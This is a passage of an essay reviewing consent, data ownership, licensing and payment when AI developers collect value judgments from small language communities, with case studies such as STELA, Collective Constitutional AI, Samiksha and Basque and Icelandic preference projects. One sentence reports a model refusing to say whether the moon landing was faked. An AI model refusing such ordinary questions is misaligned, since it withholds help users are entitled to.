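Hirmer and colleagues advise giving people a stated period in which to withdraw, along with a local telephone number and the name of a responsible person in the area. For training data, the period should end shortly before training starts, and somebody should remind participants when the date is near. These steps take time that the linguist could spend asking about values. They are manageable with six consultants but would take a lot of time with 200 people in 20 villages.

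### Meetings in Bangladesh, prompts in Australia

*Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026) describes a government project that recorded 42 language varieties in Bangladesh, with 77 speakers and 43 validators, who checked the recordings. Before fieldwork, the team met with community leaders and other members in eight regions to explain the project and hear their views. It then obtained informed consent from every speaker and validator. When the data for a language were ready, community members reviewed and accepted them, and the team corrected any mistakes they found. This review gave people a chance to object once they knew what the material contained.

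After that, speakers had less control. The project put the whole dataset online without access restrictions, and Rashid leaves the right to withdraw data to future phases, by which time other people may have copies. The schedule also allowed only four days in the field for each language, which gave speakers little time to reconsider. Most of the material was set words, sentences and conversations that speakers translated into their own language, so sharing it was less risky for them than sharing opinions about their relatives would be.

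Hutchinson and colleagues describe a project that avoids collecting the most sensitive material. Google and the University of Western Australia want to improve speech recognition for Aboriginal English, which about 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak. Two of the researchers had previously recorded "yarning", an Indigenous form of storytelling and conversation, in which people talked about dispossession, trauma and suicide. Those recordings remain closed, but the new ones were meant for Google and probably for open release, so the researchers excluded unstructured yarning and taboo cultural material.

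An Indigenous-owned company designed prompts on general topics in consultation with an Indigenous advisory committee. The university's ethics board and Google's privacy and legal teams reviewed the consent forms. Indigenous research assistants were to screen the recordings and erase anything culturally unsafe, such as stories about specific people or places, before others received them. This screening was meant to protect people the speaker couldn't consent for, such as family members affected by a story about a dead relative. Hutchinson and colleagues describe the design but don't report how well the screening worked.

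The same rule would remove a lot of useful material from a project about values. Mara's story involves a death, a quarrel and a piece of land, so most of Ana's judgments would be excluded, and the developer might be left with only opinions about subjects like greetings and recipes. The project could instead record that a subject is off limits without recording anything else about it. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) uses the term "productive non-recognition" for cases in which a community would rather a system did not recognise or record certain speech. Consultants could similarly mark "the assistant should not discuss this" as the best reply and give no further details.

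### When the community has to agree too

Community consent is permission from a group or its recognised bodies, in addition to each participant's own. The case for it is stronger with norm data than with preference data. Ana can decide for herself whether to reveal her own preferences. But when she says what people in the village expect, she also describes her neighbours, and a developer may build her account into an assistant that presents it to strangers as local custom. The neighbours have a stake in this even if they never answered a question. Similarly, for health research, Halmai, Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue in *Common Rule Revisions to Govern Machine Learning on Indigenous Data* that American rules on research with human subjects should give more weight to collective harms.

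For Indigenous peoples, the main standard is free, prior and informed consent, meaning that a people agrees without pressure, before the work begins, and with a proper understanding of it. The United Nations (2007) Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples uses the phrase repeatedly. Article 19 requires states to seek this consent, through a people's own representative institutions, before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect that people. Article 11 requires states to provide redress when cultural or intellectual property has been taken without such consent. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their traditional knowledge and oral traditions.

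None of these articles mentions datasets, and the duty to obtain consent falls on states, not on companies or linguists. In a draft study, *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples counts information about a people's language and culture as Indigenous data, and says that anyone collecting data concerning Indigenous peoples should follow the same standard of consent. The Expert Mechanism is an advisory body, so its study doesn't bind developers. In July 2026, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus told the Expert Mechanism that others were already scraping and compiling its peoples' languages and oral histories without consent (*EMRIP19*, 2026).

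Community permission doesn't replace individual consent. Rice (2004), in *Ethical issues in linguistic fieldwork*, recalls that researchers in Canada's Northwest Territories needed a licence as early as 1973, and had to obtain permission from the band council, a First Nation's local government. Councils and other local bodies helped Rice find excellent speakers, but one council also said not to pay anyone, a condition that one woman who worked extensively with Rice would not have chosen. Two years later, she said it wasn't worth her while to do so again.

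### When leaders and members disagree

If a community's leaders approve a study and a member refuses to take part, the refusal should stand. Hirmer and colleagues treat the leaders' permission as a first step, after which the researcher still needs each person's consent. Because a chief's approval can sound like an order, the researcher can ask people one at a time and tell the leaders beforehand that she won't report who declined.

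Refusing to take part only partly protects a person. A neighbour can keep his own answers out of the data, but he can't stop Ana from describing his village. If most of the people the linguist approaches refuse, she shouldn't present the answers of the few who agreed as the village's norms, even if the leaders approve.

Consent is harder to settle when members agree and leaders refuse. Thieberger and Musgrave ask whether a community should be able to veto the use of material that a member explicitly agreed to, and leave the question open. A veto makes sense for a secret story, which may not be one person's to give away, but less sense for Ana's opinion of how her uncle behaves. Leaders who object to what women say about inheritance may be protecting their own position, and Rice warns that a local government may represent one faction and keep a researcher away from another. The UN Declaration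 doesn't settle the matter, because it recognises the rights of both individuals and peoples.

A project that wants to publish norm data under the village's name needs the village's agreement, so it should drop that plan if the recognised leaders refuse. Ana's preferences are her own, and the project could still include them in a larger dataset that doesn't name the village. But she has to go on living there after the linguist leaves. If the leaders could work out that she had defied them, the linguist should probably turn down her offer, although Robinson calls this sort of protection paternalistic.

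### Too few people to be anonymous

Whether the leaders could identify Ana depends largely on how many people she could be. Rashid's dataset includes Rengmitcha, which has about six remaining speakers, all over 60, and Kharia, which may have only five. Each entry has ten fields, one of which is the speaker's name. Including names may be appropriate for a word list, because many speakers want credit. Rice quotes a 1992 Linguistic Society of America statement that leaving out speakers' names can do them a disservice. But a speaker may want her name on a folk tale and not on a judgment about her in-laws, so a project should ask about each separately.

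Deleting the names wouldn't hide six people, since knowing only that a speaker was a woman might narrow the choice to two or three. Larger communities have a similar problem. In a village of 300 adults, suppose that half are women, a fifth are over 60 and a tenth have worked abroad. If these traits are unrelated, the number of people who fit all three is about

$$300 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 3$$

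Totals can also reveal individual answers. If a project reports that all six speakers called a reply wrong, everyone knows what each of them said. If it reports a vote of five to one, the five can identify the sixth by comparing their answers. Recordings are even harder to disguise. *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset, includes precautions against voice cloning and biometric profiling, but these can't prevent relatives from recognising a speaker's voice.

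A project in such a small community can't promise anonymity. The linguist should tell speakers plainly that neighbours may work out who said what, and let them remove answers before anyone else sees them. The project could also keep the most sensitive judgments in a private test set and publish only the models' scores, though developers would then have less data to train on.

### A box to tick

Crowdworkers typically consent by reading a page of text and clicking a button. This gives everyone the same information, leaves the project with a written record, and lets workers who dislike the terms decline privately. To decline, Ana has to refuse a guest who has travelled a long way and may already have the council's approval. A clear form may be enough for someone who reads well, knows what a chatbot is, and would be hard to identify among millions of fellow speakers.

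In a small community, clicking "I agree" on a consent form is often not enough for informed consent. The click doesn't show whether the person understood the text, and it doesn't give their neighbours' permission. If the form covers every use at once, someone who would let their judgments be used for private testing but not published has to agree to both or not take part.

Projects can combine a form with a conversation. For *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a speech dataset in Kenyan languages, staff briefed contributors and answered their questions. Contributors then had to read the terms and consent before they could create a profile in the app. People who can't read would need someone to go through the terms with them. A form makes it easy to refuse, and a linguist working without an app can do the same. She can explain the project on a day before the first session and tell people that nobody will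 ask why if they don't come.

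## Who controls the data, and what are contributors owed?

Once Ana has agreed to take part, somebody still has to decide who keeps her answers, who may copy or sell them, and what she gets in return. Data sovereignty is a community's authority over how others collect, store and use data about or from it. Asking people for their opinions doesn't give them this authority. *COACT*, a guide by Petti, Claus and colleagues to building language technology with communities, describes a "ladder of participation" with informing and consulting people on the middle rungs, and partnership and handing over control near the top. It cites a finding that most participatory AI projects still only inform or consult.

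### Work without pay or credit

The survey by Ousidhoum and colleagues shows what can happen when nobody settles these questions first. Between June and October 2024, they contacted people working on low- and medium-resource languages through social media, online groups and direct emails. Of the 81 who replied, more than 67% said that at least once they hadn't received proper credit for their work. Credit could mean payment, authorship or both, so the figure doesn't show how many people worked unpaid. Among those who had spent between a day and more than a month annotating data, 40% reported negative experiences.

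Part of the reason is that researchers who can't find speakers on crowdwork platforms turn to friends and online volunteers, and often lack the money to pay them. Crowdworkers see the pay before they accept a task, but requests to friends seldom mention it. About 60% of respondents wanted to build technology for their own language, which makes it easy to suggest that helping the language is payment enough. Respondents had heard this appeal from both small research groups and large technology companies. Some junior researchers were told that joining a project would look good on their CVs, and some people were offered company merchandise for months of work.

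Volunteering isn't always exploitation. According to *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026), a small core group of volunteers has produced most of the project's datasets in Ghanaian languages. But people who volunteer for their own project can decide what happens to the results, which volunteers for a company usually can't do.

Some survey respondents had seen prominent researchers take first authorship of papers to which they had contributed little. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey. The respondents were researchers and practitioners, so their experiences may also differ from those of a village consultant. Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend legally binding contracts for annotators and an agreement, before work starts, on which contributions will earn authorship.

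### What speakers asked for

Speakers don't all want the same kind of control. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager, Mager and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous peoples of the Americas. Most wanted automatic translation for their languages, and 77% said their community placed no restrictions on sharing its language with outsiders. Many also wanted the data to be public. One participant distrusted academic institutions because they held recordings that the participant's community couldn't access.

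The 22 participants disagreed more about who should own the data. The community received 29.4% of the answers, participating speakers 20.6%, and the outside research group 17%. These can't be shares of participants, because 29.4% of 22 isn't a whole number, so people probably chose more than one owner. Mager and colleagues advise agreeing on ownership with participants before the work begins and making a separate financial agreement for any commercial use. They also report the concern that some communities rely on outsiders not understanding their language to keep meetings and decisions private, which bears directly on collecting value judgments.

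Mager and colleagues recruited participants online and through people they already knew. They warn that the answers are personal opinions and may not hold outside the Americas. The questions were also about translation, and people might be less willing to share judgments of a neighbour's behaviour than to share vocabulary.

*Not always about you* (Liu, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) reports more specific requests from communities with very few speakers. Karuk, a language of northern California, has about 25 speakers. Some are Master Speakers, fluent community members who teach apprentices. According to the paper, Master Speakers want at least "co-use copyright" over all the data, and their descendants would inherit this copyright. They should also receive physical copies and be able to remove gossip or culturally sensitive material before the data becomes public.

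These terms would stop a linguist from taking Ana's recordings away and restricting access to them. Inheritance could be awkward, though, because the grandchildren who inherited her remarks about her in-laws would also be descended from those in-laws.

Two linguists working on Cayuga, an Iroquoian language with about 50 elderly first-language speakers, first asked community members whether they would want a program that splits words into meaningful parts. The members replied that colour-coding the parts of verbs had already helped students. The linguists then began annotating words from a published grammar, and had annotated 262 when they described the project.

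Liu and colleagues also surveyed 23 language teachers from four North American communities. Most thought speech recognition could be useful, but one called it a way for linguists to get funding while taking money from speech communities. The survey was informal and asked about tools, not ownership. The advice on copyright comes instead from the researchers' work with particular speakers, and one lead author is Karuk.

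### One set of principles and three licences

Marivate lists four instruments meant to help communities keep ownership of their language data. One is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over it. People who use the data should be able to show how they support the community, and should put its rights and wellbeing first at every stage.

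The other three are licences. Te Hiku Media, a charitable Māori media organisation in New Zealand, wrote the Kaitiakitanga licences for its language tools. "Kaitiaki" means something like "guardian". *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents a licence designed for a set of recordings in isiXhosa, a South African language. Okorie and Omino developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) with African dataset creators and other legal scholars, and present it in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (2025). CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, has published a summary of NOODL's terms.

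| Instrument | Who may use the data or tool | On what terms | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Each community decides | Each community decides | Nobody, unless a funder, archive or contract requires CARE |
| Kaitiakitanga (speech tools) | People whose aims fit Māori customs and values | No surveillance, tracking, mining of Māori data or building of Māori text and speech collections | Te Hiku Media, through an agreement that users sign |
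| Esethu | Researchers anywhere, and companies that obtain a commercial licence | Free for non-commercial use; companies pay a fee unless they are African | The dataset's makers and their data partner |
| NOODL | Anyone | Free in developing countries if the data stay there; users elsewhere owe royalties or other benefits | The dataset's creators |

Working products already use the Kaitiakitanga licences. Te Hiku Media's pronunciation app, Rongo, processes recordings on the user's phone and collects only those the user decides to share. Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the shared recordings and promises to use them only in line with its values and to support the Māori language. Other organisations need its approval to use the licence. A New Zealand government team obtained this approval for cultural content (Service Innovation Lab, *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*) but kept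 ordinary open licences for its other work.

Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, notes that the country's Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy rights, and suggests that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence against misuse. This works for Te Hiku Media, which has its own technology and more than 30 years of history with the tribes that set it up. But a village of 300 adults may have nobody who can assess a company's request, let alone take the company to court.

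The Esethu licence has had a much smaller trial, using ten hours of speech from eight paid speakers. Training on the recordings cut a speech recogniser's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%, which shows that the data are useful but doesn't test the licence. All commercial proceeds must fund more data in isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, another African language. Rajab and colleagues project that this could expand the dataset from 10 to 893 hours in a year, but they report no actual licence income.

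The projection is also hard to reconcile with its stated assumptions. Monthly revenue starts at 1% of the cost of making the original dataset and grows by 20% each quarter. Over a year, this comes to

$$3 \times (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) \approx 16.1$$

or about 16% of the original cost. At the original cost per hour, that would pay for fewer than two more hours of speech. Reaching 893 hours would require far cheaper recording or far more revenue.

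NOODL is meant to avoid treating unequal users as equals, but its terms depend on the user's country, which reflects those inequalities only roughly. A large company in a developing country can use a small minority's data without paying, while a Karuk programmer in California would owe something for using African data. The Esethu fee has a similar problem, since a company qualifies as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, however rich it is.

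At least two datasets use the NOODL licence, although Tarkowski (2026), in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, describes it as a single licence applied to a single dataset. One is a collection of South African terms, described in *Mafoko* (2025). The other contains Setswana texts labelled for sentiment. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) says that researchers may use it for non-commercial work, while commercial users must approach its creators. CIPIT's summary doesn't limit royalties or benefits to commercial use, so a university group in Europe could be unsure whether it owes anything. The Mafoko data are also on public websites such as GitHub, where it is hard to keep them within developing countries.

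### What control remains after training?

A licence is easiest to enforce while the data are recognisable. If a company put Ana's recorded answers on its website, the village could compare them with its own copy. But if the company mixed her 12 judgments with thousands of others to train a reward model, nobody outside the company could easily tell. The company could then use the reward model to judge a million new pairs of answers and sell the results as a dataset that contained none of the village's records, even though those records had helped to produce it.

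Copyright may not help, because it generally protects the way someone expresses something, not the bare fact that Ana chose the card marked "wrong". Communities also often don't own the copyright in material about them. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* explains that the organisation set out to write licences for Indigenous communities, then learned that their immediate concern was cultural material whose copyright they didn't hold. Local Contexts now offers labels stating what a community expects of users. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have attached them to recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Kukutai notes that nobody can legally enforce the labels, and a label on a recording doesn't carry over to a model trained on it.

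Te Hiku Media tries to keep control at a later stage. Its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* extends guardianship to models derived from the data as well as the data themselves. Other programs can use its speech tools through an API without Te Hiku Media handing over the training data. It also forbids using Kaituhi, another of its tools, to build Māori datasets or language models. Without such a ban, a company could use a speech tool to transcribe hours of Māori radio and train a competing system on the transcripts.

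Some Māori organisations also want control of the computers that hold their data. Mathieson (2026), in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*, reports on a new network run by Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of a group of tribal leaders. The network has seven sites and room for 11 petabytes, according to NBR's *Māori data finds its fortress*. Such storage lets the data's owners decide who gets a copy.

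A village could do something similar on a single laptop by keeping its judgments as a private test set and publishing only the models' scores. Developers would then have to ask the village each time they wanted a new model scored, whereas they could reuse a copy of training data without asking again.

### Open release or restricted access?

With an open licence, a student or small research group can start work without asking permission, and other researchers can check the labels and repeat the analysis. For the sake of openness, *Swivuriso* uses a licence that requires little more than attribution, although the paper acknowledges that such licences often fail to protect Indigenous knowledge or give local people a say. It also notes that restrictions on access already hold back many researchers in poorer countries. Custom licences can make this worse, and Okorie and Omino acknowledge that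 combining datasets released under different licences creates legal uncertainty.

Projects can't always choose their own licence. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences, notes that funders often require one of its licences for research they pay for. It also acknowledges that these licences can't prevent extractive reuse of open material.

Tarkowski argues that identical terms favour whoever has the most resources. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company can both download an African dataset for free, but the company has the computers, money and staff to turn it into a product. It may take over the market before local developers can release anything. Tarkowski therefore considers having to ask permission a useful obstacle, because it gives the people who made the data a chance to negotiate.

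A village's bargaining power depends on how much developers want its data. A developer who can get cheap comparisons from an LLM judge may do without the village's judgments if the village charges for them. Restricting access would then protect people's privacy but bring in no money, and the developer's assistant might serve the village worse.

For value judgments from a small community, restricted access still seems the better starting point, because nobody can take back a public release. The project can keep much of the benefit of checking if it publishes its questions, sampling methods and overall results where these don't identify anyone, and lets outside researchers inspect the records under an agreement. Someone has to handle their requests, though, and Marivate warns that this kind of governance takes considerable time and trust. The case for open release is stronger for word lists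 and other material that people are happy to share.

### Wages, royalties, authorship and training

Piece rates, the usual arrangement in crowdwork, suit field interviews badly. If Ana's two sessions each lasted an hour and a project paid her a dollar for each of her 12 judgments, she would earn $6 an hour, with nothing extra for explaining her reasons or suggesting a better reply. Piece rates also encourage people to hurry, and to make up an opinion if "I don't know" earns nothing. Hourly pay avoids these problems because Ana earns the same whether she judges six stories or spends the whole hour on one.

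Royalties give contributors a share of later sales. Karya, a non-profit in India, pays people wages to produce language data and royalties when it resells the data. Marivate mentions Karya when discussing how community-owned data could survive after a research grant ends. Each contributor's royalties may be small, though. If a dataset of 10,000 judgments earned $10,000, split equally among the judgments, Ana would get another $12. The project would also have to keep track of her, and later her heirs, for as long as the data sold. The Esethu arrangement avoids this by spending the proceeds on new data, which creates paid work for speakers but gives the original eight no automatic share.

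Authorship matters most to people who might want a career in research. Ousidhoum and colleagues suggest telling annotators that they can become co-authors if they help with tasks such as designing the study, analysing errors or writing. A local assistant who wrote Mara's story with the linguist might value co-authorship, but Ana might prefer a public acknowledgement or no mention at all.

The benefits of training can last longer than any payment. Liu and colleagues recommend teaching young community members to document their language, and Mager and colleagues want more support for Indigenous researchers and engineers. A village that wanted to run its own tests or assess requests for data would need somebody with these skills. But training reaches only a few people, and the people running a project could easily use it as an excuse for unpaid work. The linguist should pay trainees while they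 learn, and pay Ana for her time at the end of each session, since there may never be any royalties.

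## What happened when communities were asked directly?

Since 2022, several teams have asked particular communities questions about AI and published the answers. Some asked for rules, some for test questions, and some for choices between two replies. None worked with a language that has only a few hundred speakers, but several used so few participants that a small community could try the same thing.

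### Turning comments into rules

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind sought rules for chatbots from people whom developers seldom consult. Between December 2022 and March 2023, they held discussions with 44 people in the United States: a women's group of 12, a Latina/o/x group of 9, an African American group of 11 and a Southeast Asian group of 12. Each group was split into two 90-minute online sessions of four to six people. Participants had to speak fluent English and received $150 each.

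Participants judged invented conversations between a user and a chatbot. The researchers first asked experts on abusive speech to list themes for each group, such as harmful stereotypes. A language model then wrote both sides of hundreds of conversations on these themes between a hostile user and a chatbot. For each session, the researchers picked six to ten that people might disagree about, leaving out replies that were plainly harmless or very offensive.

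In one conversation, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about scholarships for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot says the user is probably eligible. When the user mentions having worked as a software engineer for five years, it says they no longer count as underprivileged. One participant thought the chatbot should have said it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could.

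Before the session, participants rated each conversation alone on a seven-point scale, from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate", and could explain their rating. They then discussed it with a moderator and the other participants, and rated it again without seeing anyone else's rating.

Two of the researchers separately drafted a rule from each objection and each suggestion for a better reply. For example, a participant said that one answer "came off as judgmental and mean", which became a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. The researchers kept rules that only one of them had drafted, and merged rules that came up in several sessions. Three groups had objected, in slightly different words, to a chatbot that assumes it knows what users want, and these objections became a single rule against assuming anything about a user's identity, preferences or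 intentions. Four outside experts checked that the final 38 rules matched what participants had said.

Bergman and colleagues then compared this list with the published rules for three models of the time: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories. A rule could belong to more than one, so the 38 rules received 47 codes. These are the seven categories that show the main differences:

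| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Honest | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Rights-respecting | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Total codes | 82 | 24 | 15 | 47 |

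Ten of the 47 STELA codes concerned impartiality, while none of Claude's 82 did. Participants also wanted sources for factual claims, more context, and less certainty about complicated social questions. The developers' lists gave much more space to preventing harm.

The percentages describe lists of rules, not how many people wanted something, so a rule drafted from one person's remark counts as much as one that came up in all four groups. The choice of conversations also affected the result, because participants saw few seriously offensive replies and had less reason to ask for rules against threats. The zero for Claude depends partly on the categories. The researchers counted a rule against racial prejudice as "impartial" but gave freedom from discrimination as an example of a right, and Claude's rules had nine codes in the rights category.

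Some rules came from only one group. Latina/o/x participants didn't want the chatbot to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", and African American participants didn't want it to infer anyone's race from skin colour. A developer can act on requests this specific. The percentages for each group are less informative, because each group's rules received only 21 to 30 codes, and moving one code would change a percentage by three to five points.

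Bergman and colleagues didn't train a model on the rules, so nobody knows whether the rules would have improved its answers. They also had the rules separately reviewed against legal and human-rights standards, which revealed some conflicts. They left the reviewers' advice out of the list of rules because it didn't come from the participants.

### Rules chosen by vote

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) did train a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation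 to remove duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, 275 statements remained.

A plain majority vote would have let the largest group decide everything. The researchers instead used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike. The score of a statement $s$ is then the product, over all groups $g$, of the estimated probability that a member of the group agrees with it:

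$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Polis divided the participants into two groups. Huang and colleagues selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which a statement would reach if about 85% of each group agreed with it.

This rule protects a dissenting group, but it also excludes the subjects on which people most need guidance. Suppose a village used the same threshold, and Polis divided the villagers into an older and a younger group. If 98% of one group and 95% of the other agree that the assistant should be polite, that statement scores 0.93 and passes. If 95% of the older group but only 40% of the younger group agree that the assistant shouldn't contradict an elder in public, that statement scores 0.38 and fails. The opposite statement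 would also fail. The assistant would then have to be polite to Mara, but the rest of its answer would depend on what it had learned elsewhere.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus partly addresses this, but it can only protect groups that Polis detects, and Polis groups people by how they vote, not by the language they share. Ten members of a small community would probably be placed in one of the two large groups. Even in the smaller one, which had 386 people, agreement would fall by less than three percentage points if all ten switched from agreeing to disagreeing.

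The researchers turned the chosen statements into instructions for comparing answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model with these instructions and another with Anthropic's own principles, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The model trained with the public's principles showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability.

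Human raters found the model with the public's principles about as helpful as the model with Anthropic's principles, but they slightly preferred the latter on harmlessness. Its 22-point Elo lead means that raters would choose it in about 53% of comparisons. The models also handled disputed subjects differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's principles explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

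These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable. They don't show that the model followed the public's principles, which Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows any single principle. The method also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

The method would need changes before a community new to AI could use it. The researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data even when the researchers tried to explain the subject. The filter would have excluded Ana. For such communities, the researchers recommend more education, more time for deliberation, and language and presentation that fit local norms.

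The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* applied the idea to smaller groups. Its partners included Nigerian social media influencers, people returning to society after long prison terms, and Sri Lankan journalists who wanted a model fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Each group proposed and voted on principles through Polis. When a user asks a question, the model compares it with the group's principles, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. Because the project didn't retrain the model, the principles stay separate from it, and a group can delete one it regrets, which it couldn't do with a judgment used in training.

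All three groups finished their principles and got a working chatbot, but many members hardly used it afterwards. The Collective Intelligence Project attributes this partly to the choice of a personal assistant, since people can tell any chatbot what they want. It now thinks shared rules make more sense for systems that people can't adjust themselves, such as a tutoring program for a whole school district.

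The groups also agreed easily on ideas like "be respectful" but found it much harder to say what these meant in practice. The most useful principles were concrete. For example, the former prisoners wanted the chatbot to recommend a lawyer before a parole officer, because what someone tells a therapist employed by a parole department can get back to the officer. The project's account omits the number of participants and doesn't compare the chatbots' answers with ordinary ones, so it is better evidence of what people asked for than of whether the chatbots provided it. For future projects, it suggests starting with questions that existing models answer badly.

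### Letting people write the questions

Samiksha, a project that Hamna and colleagues ran in India between June and August 2025, tested how well chatbots answered health questions. Researchers from Microsoft Research India, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project interviewed five civil-society organisations, most of which had already set up health chatbots. They had planned to ask for sample questions with ideal answers, but soon switched to open conversations because the organisations had little time.

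The organisations didn't always agree. One favoured a reassuring, even slightly optimistic answer that sent the user to a nearby clinic. Another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers combined their advice into eight subjects, such as maternal health and care of the elderly, and four criteria for a good answer: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

Fifteen paid workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions. Many were about families as much as medicine, including two that would be unlikely to appear in a translated medical exam. One asks what to do when the older women at home say a mother should breastfeed straight after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. The other asks whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children.

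Even open-ended questions can reflect the researchers' examples. After the workers saw a sample question about snakebite, several wrote about rat bites. The team also had workers adapt 260 English questions from a working chatbot's logs into each language. Many of these made little sense outside their original conversations, so the researchers left them out of the tests.

The models Sarvam-M, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 405B answered the 810 questions. Twenty-three people, 12 of whom had also written questions, judged the answers. They rated each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on the four criteria. They also compared the answers in pairs and chose the one they personally preferred, or "not sure". They recorded a spoken explanation for every judgment, which would suit people who are more comfortable talking than writing. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, did the same tasks in text.

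The two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, gave nearly every answer high marks, while people were stricter and their marks varied more. Across individual answers, the correlation between people's scores and either judge's was only about 0.13, compared with about 0.40 between the two judges. People and judges agreed least about helpfulness, where the correlation was 0.09 for GPT-4o and indistinguishable from zero for Sarvam-M.

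The overall rankings differed less. People and both LLM judges put Llama last. People and Sarvam-M, which was judging its own answers among the others, preferred Qwen3 overall, whereas GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Either judge would have been enough for a developer who only wanted to eliminate the weakest model, but not for one who wanted to know which answers people found helpful.

A low correlation doesn't prove the people were right, because careless or inconsistent human ratings would also lower it, as would LLM judges that give almost everything the same mark. The raters said they found accuracy hard to assess, and Hamna and colleagues want medical experts to judge it in future. They conclude that LLM judges could do a first round of ranking, with people checking the important or risky cases. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a newer judge might do better.

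The question writers were aged 19 to 36 and mostly university-educated, so their questions about ageing parents took the children's perspective. Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam each have at least tens of millions of speakers. The project did not release a modified model. Its comparisons could serve as preference data because raters chose the answers they personally preferred, but they cover only 2,430 distinct pairs of answers.

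### Choosing between answers in Basque and Icelandic

Much larger numbers are possible in a smaller language if it has enough educated speakers online. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes a Basque chatbot whose makers still had no human preference data in Basque, so they machine-translated an English dataset of almost 64,000 samples rated by GPT-4. A model trained this way learns GPT-4's preferences among English answers rather than the preferences of Basque speakers.

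In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) used a website where, for 14 days, anyone who spoke Basque could write a prompt and compare two models' answers. About 1,680 people took part, nearly twice the number of Seri speakers, and they recorded 12,890 preferences. They judged content and language separately, choosing the better answer or a tie for each. If the two choices conflicted, the website asked which answer was better overall.

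Separating content from language matters because many models write poor Basque, and a speaker might reject good advice for its grammar. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into scores. Their largest Basque-adapted Llama model scored 1,083 for language, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1,082) and GPT-4o (1,093). For content, it scored 1,127 against GPT-4o's 1,183. With a single question, they couldn't have told whether the model's weakness was content or language.

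People's choices also differed from standard test results. Claude scored higher than GPT-4o on every Basque test with reported results for both models, but people preferred GPT-4o's answers.

The organisers offered prizes to the most active users, which attracted more people but also some who clicked as fast as they could to win. The organisers had to find and ban them. Most participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants could ask about anything, so the dataset isn't specifically about values, and somebody would have to search it for conversations like Mara's. Sainz and colleagues used the preferences to rank models and released the preference data, but left training on it to future work.

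Icelandic preferences did go into training. OpenAI's undated account, *Government of Iceland*, describes how Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, assembled 40 volunteers to improve GPT-4. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a volunteer picked the best one and edited it until it was right. OpenAI then trained the model further on the results. OpenAI says this method produces results with just 100 examples, whereas an earlier attempt with 300,000 was disappointing. But the earlier attempt used GPT-3, a much weaker model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the method contributed. After one round, the model still made mistakes.

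The volunteers were mainly teaching grammar and facts about Iceland. One sample question asks whether Icelandic babies commonly nap outside in their prams. GPT-4 correctly answered that they do, and the corrected version changes only the grammar and spelling of its Icelandic.

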